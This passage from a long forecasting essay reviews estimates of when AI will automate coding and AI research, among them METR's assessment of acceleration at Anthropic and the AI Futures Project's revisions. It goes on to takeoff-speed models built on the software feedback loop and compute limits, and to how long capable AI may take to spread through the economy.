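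Forecasters therefore rely on surveys. Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 4 in an April 2026 survey, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. After correcting for an unusually strong model, Lifland and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about three and a half months. With an uplift of 4 and that doubling time, the automated coder would arrive at the start of 2027. Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, though a constant exaggeration would distort the level more than the trend.

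A May survey by METR (2026) points to a slower trend. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The added value therefore rose from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every seven months. The expected rise from 1 to 1.5 in the next year is a doubling every 20 months, and at that pace an uplift of 20 would take until about 2033. The comparison is loose, since value usually rises less than speed, but the extrapolation assumes that growth will stay exponential, and people who reported rapid growth did not expect that.

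### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions often enough that a reader can see what each kind of evidence did to the date.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | Automated Coder, early 2032 | A new model, with later dates than before |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | Task lengths were growing faster, and Opus 4.6 did well |
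| August 2026 | Automated Coder, November 2027 | Automated Coder, January 2030 | Uplift and company revenue joined task length as methods |
| November 2026 | SAR, 2027 | SAR, 2027 | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |

In April the group also gave weight to the AI Futures Project's observation that coding agents had suddenly become popular, and a little weight to researchers at AI companies, who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. In August its members called the change slight and said they mainly felt more confident, because three methods had given similar dates. They still disagreed widely about how uncertain the dates were. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ended in April 2030, Halstead's in 2050 and Lifland's in 2070, although all three used the same model and had discussed the same evidence.

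The change in the last row is larger than it looks, because a SAR is harder to build than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a SAR arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods for November. If research ability keeps improving at its recent rate, they get July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate for November, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring those futures to also match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026 made the date later, because it excluded many of the steepest paths.

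Most of these methods depend on about a year of data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the methods were independent.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The November revision is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

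METR began with an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, and included three unreleased Anthropic models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for what the index might miss, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

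METR then looked for causes of the acceleration and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, could not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

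Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same number, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives about 1.2 and 2.4. The lower figure is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, as Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

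The middle figure surprised people. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. In August he thought that AI made engineers about twice as fast at coding, which translates into a much smaller gain in overall progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, doubling its speed makes her only a third faster, and her experiments still have to wait for computing power. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, AI must be helping far more than he had assumed, or helping with much more than code. The group has examined several possible faults in its model without reaching a firm conclusion.

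The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR found such reports hard to interpret. A twelvefold gain for each researcher alongside a twofold gain in progress suggests heavy exaggeration, a lot of waiting for experiments, or both.

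### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can check the benchmark trend but not most of the reasoning behind the 80%. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

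The estimated trend depends on analysts' choices. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or that scores might understate Anthropic's earlier progress.

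The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist explains the data differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the gain from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

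This is a serious objection to the 80% figure. METR argues that other causes can't explain why the acceleration lasted, but that argument is much weaker if OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without much help from AI. METR does accept that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and says AI's share has grown since. It also saw the redacted evidence. But from the public evidence alone, a forecaster should give the late-arrival explanation a substantial probability.

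The source of the gain affects the date because a one-off gain leaves progress fast but steady, while a gain from AI's own research could keep growing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the extreme case, a simple extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. Even with steady progress at the present pace, Lifland and colleagues get a SAR by about the end of 2027, so the objection weakens their case but does not justify a return to the old dates.

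Mowshowitz thinks they have moved a little too far, mainly because the measurements are noisy and small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when a SAR arrives. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also thinks that many of the people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same thing.

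### The case for decades

In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work, which was earlier than his 2023 forecast. He extends a trend measured in money, because no benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work and a general sense that AI has become more impressive has no obvious endpoint.

Wages make up about 60% of American output, and jobs that people could do from home earn about 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil estimates roughly $20 trillion for the whole world. He then projects when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that sum. If revenue keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's revenue had been rising by about the same amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil thinks that is too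 pessimistic and settles on a curve in between, in which growth slows by about 30% with every doubling. His precedent is internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has had at most two real doublings since 2000.

A second calculation gives a similar date. If chips keep getting cheaper at their recent rate, then in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Erdil thinks AI will need at least as much computation as the people it replaces, because the remaining work is the kind that brains do efficiently. Computers are far better than people at arithmetic, but their advantage is much smaller at long tasks in messy surroundings.

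He also doubts that AI can speed up its own development much through software alone, because researchers need experiments and data as well as ideas. METR's report is evidence against that doubt. Anthropic's progress accelerated without any acceleration in training computation, and METR expected no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it isn't confident. But a doubling is far less than the tenfold acceleration that Erdil gave about a 10% chance. METR also measured well-specified tasks, so its results barely weaken his argument about messy work.

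Revenue has not yet shown the slowdown he expects. The AI Futures Project noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold a year, into the tens of billions of dollars. But one company's sales may not represent the whole industry, and internet companies also looked unstoppable in 1999. His forecast was also closer to the others than its median suggests, because he gave full automation of remote work within ten years about a 30% chance, which is high enough that a pension fund should take it into account.

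### Planning around a wide range

Ord thinks it is mostly a mistake to argue over whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people disagree, drawing on different fields and rules of thumb that no single person can fully judge. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must be nearly certain that she sees things more clearly than her peers, most of whom give wide ranges. Forethought splits Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by American presidential term, giving 28% to the present term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after, and 24% to everything later. By this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

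The argument against false precision is persuasive, but it doesn't include a way to decide how much weight each expert deserves. A forecaster who weights all experts equally will barely change her forecast after a result that some of them predicted and others thought nearly impossible. It is possible to keep a wide range of dates and still shift probability toward the next two or three years after November's evidence.

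Ord's advice for planning still applies after such a shift. He compares a government that picks the most comfortable plausible date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty doesn't help either, because certainty will probably come only when advanced AI arrives. He recommends giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it.

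If advanced AI arrives late, plans built around today's governments and companies would fit badly. By 2035, other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may think quite differently about AI. A late arrival also gives slow projects, such as a doctorate, a new research field or a book, time to pay off. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. Someone who now puts that chance at 60% has a weaker but not negligible reason to start writing.

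Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from much shorter timelines. He rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, as well as plans that fail if nothing dramatic happens that year.

### What a pause does to the date

The AI Futures Project's August and November dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows development much, and that condition has become less safe.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.

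In December the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is plausible if a single company delays training but continues its research, while its rivals keep training. A pause across the whole industry that also covered research would postpone those capabilities far longer, possibly for as many years as governments were willing to enforce it.

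To get an unconditional date, a forecaster has to put a probability on such a pause. Suppose she gives a SAR by the end of 2027 a 60% chance without a serious slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a serious slowdown has a 30% chance. Her overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

The inputs are invented, but with them the forecast changes from "probably in 2027" to "probably later" without any disagreement about the technology. She should also expect the two judgements to be correlated, since the evidence that makes 2027 look likely is what led Anthropic to delay.

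## How fast AI improves once it helps to build AI

Takeoff begins when AGI or a SAR arrives. How long it lasts depends largely on whether AI that helps to build AI keeps speeding up its own progress or soon runs into limits. Researchers using much the same data give estimates ranging from months to decades, partly because they are timing different things.

### Where the clock starts and stops

| Measure | Starts with | Ends with |
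|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI roughly as capable as a human | AI far beyond humanity's combined intellect |
| Christiano | A complete four-year doubling of world output | The first one-year doubling |
| Davidson | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do all of them |

By Christiano's measure, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast if it doesn't. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years of growth at roughly six times the present rate. Some people think output will never double within a year, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff".

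Tom Davidson devised the third measure in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, and counted it as soon as employers could profitably hand it to AI within a year if they made that a priority. He started the measure at 20% because a single success, such as automated driving, might account for 5%, and AI that could do half of all tasks might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

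The period Davidson measures ends about where Bostrom's begins, so a forecaster can expect the first to last three years and the second a few months without contradicting herself. Davidson's own median for the first period was three years, and he thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year, because AGI would multiply the work going into AI software more than tenfold.

### Davidson's estimates, then and now

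Davidson gave his probabilities in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). All of them assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All cognitive tasks, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower in the research column because it is measured from an earlier starting point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so it would automate 20% of research tasks well before 20% of all tasks.

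He got these estimates by dividing the extra *effective compute* developers would need by how fast they would gain it. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that developers would need 10,000 times as much to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. With his best-guess inputs, the model predicted that this increase would take about 12 years if AI didn't help with the research, and about 5 years if it did. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, the median was 3 years.

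The last column is for the case where training AGI with 2020's algorithms would take 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶. Davidson's main assumptions gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, so anyone who now expects it by 2030 should give more weight to the last column.

Davidson, who is now at Forethought, has since worked on the narrower question of whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating once AI does all the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) thought this reasonably likely if nobody intervened, but said they couldn't be confident. Davidson also worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities on *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which concludes from preliminary evidence that AI could compress years of progress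 into months or less. Both papers mostly concern what happens after full automation, so they are more relevant to Davidson's "within another year" than to his three-year median.

### Why "slow" misleads

AI forecasters often use "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, without sudden jumps, but outsiders take it to mean a long one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner than a sharp one. If progress is smooth, developers use each improved AI to build the next, so the gains start compounding early, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

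Christiano compared the AI progress in his "slow" view to an industrial revolution running about a hundred times faster, which would take 18 months if the original took 150 years. Even so, one commenter remembered people recommending this view as the sensible alternative to Yudkowsky's. Another commenter thought Christiano had five to ten years in mind.

Davidson's estimates show how a takeoff can be short even if progress is smooth. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Developers would close a 10,000-fold gap in about six years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. The gap may also be much smaller. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes roughly ten times the computation. Developers could close a tenfold gap in 17 months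 at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster one.

The chimpanzee comparison assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which is doubtful. Machines have taken over perhaps 80% of the mental tasks people did in 1700, most of them in farming, using methods that will never automate all of them. AI might likewise do 20% of today's tasks long before it can do the rest.

A short takeoff can also come late. If training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ operations and training superintelligence takes 10³⁴, transformative AI might be decades away, and superintelligence might follow only about a year later.

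### Output, technology and ability

Christiano's test uses growth in economic output, which statisticians already measure. Kokotajlo objects that this growth lags behind what AI can do, and that more important effects may come sooner. He cares most about the point after which people can no longer do much to reduce the danger from AI. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive for ordinary jobs, but it could still help a political faction take power. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market. In either case, the danger could peak while growth still looked normal.

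Kokotajlo offered a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't clearly accelerate until about 1850. A critic replied that Britain's population had been growing unusually fast for centuries before 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

Kokotajlo prefers to judge takeoff by conditions before that point. In a slow takeoff, small failures would give warning before large ones, many developers would have comparable systems, and the public would already be alarmed. This approach makes sense for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, but a person forecasting public debt can't ignore output, because it is part of what she has to predict. If she forgets the diffusion gap, though, she might take ordinary growth in 2030 as proof that AI wasn't improving quickly.

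Ajeya Cotra proposes a different measure in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, those fields would make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes. Then, within months or even days, AI produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the factories and chip plants it depends on, so progress in physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI hold a third view, that automated science would speed up research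 modestly or only stop it from slowing down.

In the fast case, AI's abilities would improve steeply but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while physical technology would barely improve at first and then advance very quickly. So an AI researcher and a factory owner could disagree about whether the same takeoff was sudden.

### The software feedback loop

AI's abilities keep improving faster and faster only if the software feedback loop is strong enough. Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a fixed stock of chips that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

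Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the three papers for the next doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling is quicker. The doubling times then add up to less than eight months, however many doublings there are.

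The general rule depends on one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

1. To double efficiency, developers must multiply their cumulative research by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Efficiency has also doubled, so the same chips do research twice as fast.
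4. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 35% longer | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | About 29% shorter | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 |

When *r* is 2, the doubling times add up to a finite total:

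6 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 20 months.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states the same condition formally. With fixed computing power and fully automated research, efficiency grows to infinity in finite time if and only if *r* is above 1. Real software cannot become infinitely efficient, so one of the model's assumptions must fail before month 20.

The length of the first doubling matters too. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, a single developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Eth and Davidson guess that such a workforce would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling took a month, software would become about 30 times as efficient within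 a year even with *r* at 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers always do twice as much research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that, under this assumption, an infinite workforce would finish all research immediately. Real researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

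It also treats better AI as more copies of the same AI. That can be badly wrong, since even unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's weak model from 2019, would achieve little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on the automated ones can't fully make up for a shortage of people to do the rest.

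The formula keeps *r* constant, but *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the limits of what fixed hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability. Humans were the first species clever enough to do science, and developers will probably train the first automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up.

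Leaving out hardware growth, by contrast, could lead to underestimates of how fast AI would improve. Companies would keep buying chips during a takeoff, and AI could help design better ones, so progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

### Estimates of *r*

Ideas get harder to find, and *r* measures whether AI researchers multiply fast enough to make up for this. Improving computer chips has taken more and more research for decades. Even so, Davidson estimated that the cost of computing power halved five to seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, an *r* of 5 to 7, though he thought this estimate might be somewhat too high.

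For software, Eth and Davidson relied mainly on Epoch AI's study of image recognition. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised the figure to between 1 and 4, because these studies miss some improvements, such as AI gaining entirely new abilities. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because developers made all this progress while their computing power was growing.

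Ho and Whitfill later estimated *r* for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The formula above gives a similar answer for an *r* of 1.9 and a first doubling of six months. For an *r* of 1.2, the formula gives about four years.

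The data behind these estimates are poor. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers as a measure of research, but a count of language papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, use a technique that came largely from image recognition. They also tried OpenAI's own inputs. Its spending on computing had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending. In logarithms that gives

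1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is just below the threshold, but the numerator is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists recent estimates of efficiency growth that range from threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure, the same calculation gives an *r* of about 2. Public data can't yet show whether the true value is above or below 1.

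### Limited computing power

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing power on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If AI labour multiplies but the number of chips stays the same, research output will grow more slowly than the workforce.

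Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which computing supplies two-thirds of research effort and labour supplies one-third. When software efficiency doubles, research effort rises by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/3) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 3. At their central values of 1.2 and 1.9, progress slows instead of exploding, with each doubling taking about 41% or 14% longer than the one before.

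If experiments and labour were strict complements, like drivers and taxis, extra AI researchers would soon add almost nothing, whatever the value of *r*. If labour could easily replace experiments, the computing power that experiments need would hardly matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model indicated that labour could replace computing power. A second model, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI systems, indicated the opposite.

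The two models make different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest systems. Eth and Davidson give reasons to think they often don't. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and tireless AI researchers could catch design errors beforehand and stop experiments as soon as the answer was clear.

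But small experiments can miss what works only at large scale. Each increase in computing power may also have made new improvements easy to find, and this would stop if hardware were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest systems but only 1.5 for small ones, as one would expect if growth in computing power had caused part of the improvement.

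METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computation, which is some evidence against the view that computation tightly limits progress. But that computation was still growing, so the finding can't show what would happen if the growth stopped.

### Slow experiments and missing skills

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI took that long to train, software couldn't double every few days.

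Developers could avoid some of this delay by improving existing models without retraining them from scratch. They could also use some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, so a company can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That seems right if training gets shorter with each generation, but there is no direct evidence on how far developers can shorten it.

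Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In coding and mathematics, AI can generate its own attempts and learn from automatic checks, but in biology, checking an attempt often means waiting for a laboratory result.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that the feedback loop needs only the narrow skills that improve AI software. AI could become much better at those skills, and at mathematics and coding generally, while its performance in the rest of the economy improves at an ordinary pace. A forecaster who sees AI research accelerating shouldn't assume that AI will improve as quickly at nursing or sales.

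They also expect progress to come in spurts. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only the first. Even if AI cut the first step's computing to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the second step.

### How strong the loop is today

The loop is already running, but that alone doesn't make it explosive. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing. They multiply three quantities:

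- how much software efficiency rises with research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find;
- how much research effort rises with AI's abilities;
- how much AI's abilities rise with software efficiency.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They estimate that this requires each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the increase has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, roughly three-fifths of what is needed. They also found signs that the feedback loop was getting stronger.

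Their paper came out in September. METR has since assessed Anthropic, but that assessment doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic was still adding computing power. If engineers overstate how much AI helps them, the true figure is below 9%.

Better measurements would narrow the range of predictions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks mostly test software engineering rather than other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time and how research budgets are split between people and computing. Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that randomly assigns computing budgets to researchers and measures how much they discover.

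### From *r* to a length of takeoff

To estimate how long this would take, suppose that once AI research is fully automated, the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. Suppose also that superintelligence requires software 10,000 times as efficient, which is about 13 doublings. The 10,000 figure is the size of Davidson's gap, applied here to a later stage.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.9 |
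|---|---|---|
| **Research grows in step with AI labour** | 7 months | 3 to 4 months |
| **Fixed computing supplies two-thirds of research effort** | 20 years | 3 years |

The limit on computing changes the answer far more than the choice between the two values of *r* does. The bottom row is only a rough guide, because companies would keep adding chips over 20 years, which would shorten takeoff. But scarce computing would also make the first doubling take longer than a month.

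Current evidence doesn't justify ruling out either a takeoff that lasts less than a year or one that lasts several years or more. A forecaster should therefore consider at least these two cases and give each a substantial probability.

She also has to decide whether takeoff speed depends on the arrival date. Eth and Davidson argue that an early arrival makes an explosion more likely, because software would still be far from its limits and *r* would have had less time to fall. In Davidson's 2023 model, takeoff is also faster if AGI is easier to build. However, a late arrival could lead to a faster takeoff because more hardware would already be available. On balance, there is a modest case for treating a fast takeoff as somewhat more likely in the early-arrival scenarios, but nobody has measured how much more likely.

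## How long society takes to change after AI becomes capable

When AI will change employment or output depends on when capable AI arrives, how fast it improves, and how long the diffusion gap lasts. In June 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defined this gap as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, his threshold for AGI, and AI actually doing at least half of them. He also estimated two other delays that start when AI reaches that threshold.

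| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs (the diffusion gap) | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own laboratories and factories could make a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

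He gives no 75% figure for diffusion because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

Alexander expects that in most futures AI will surpass human geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading, because his median wait for superhuman AI is shorter than his median diffusion gap. He reasons that AI went from below a child's level to expert level in many fields within a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, machines took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. A shorter median doesn't guarantee that superhuman AI comes first in most futures, but with his numbers it does so about 65% of the time if the two waits are independent and follow lognormal curves, which have a long tail of late dates.

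In those futures, the AI that companies install in the sixth year is far more capable than the AI they started with. That weakens any comparison with the electric motor, but diffusion still matters because inventors usually need one generation of technology in wide use before they can devise the next. Alexander thinks slow diffusion could therefore hold back even a very intelligent AI.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts the prominent views on AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades or longer, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. The alarmed and the patient disagree largely about how long capable AI will take to spread through the economy.

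### Why the gap could be long

When factory owners first bought electric power, they replaced the steam boiler with an electric generator and kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building. This didn't work well. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says it took 40 years to develop an approach that did. Because electricity can carry power wherever it is useful, owners could rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, but they also had to change how they trained, hired and dismissed workers. Personal computers spread faster. Alexander estimates that about 20 years passed between computers becoming invaluable for most jobs and most jobs using them.

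Narayanan expects AI to affect the economy in four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and finally adaptation, when organisations rebuild their work around the technology. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, which took up AI early.

Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for the result. If AI reduced coding time to zero, engineers would finish their work 1.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 2/3). This explains AI's slow effects today better than it explains a long delay between AGI and social change, because AI that met Alexander's threshold could also do most of the other two-thirds.

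Employers also need reliability, which has improved less than ability. An AI agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts may handle the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case an employer can hand those tasks over. If it fails at random, someone has to check all of its work. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

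Alexander thinks that if the gap lasts longer than ten years, regulation will almost certainly be the reason. Some laws forbid AI to do a job without a human in charge, and legislators may have good reasons to keep them. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), includes an International Monetary Fund estimate that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by more than 30%.

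The investment that has to come first also takes time. Economists who answered the survey by Karger and colleagues pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that money spent on them doesn't make workers more productive until companies have learned to use them. In a forecast that Cunningham summarises, Goldman Sachs observed that productivity booms have tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology.

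### Why it could be short

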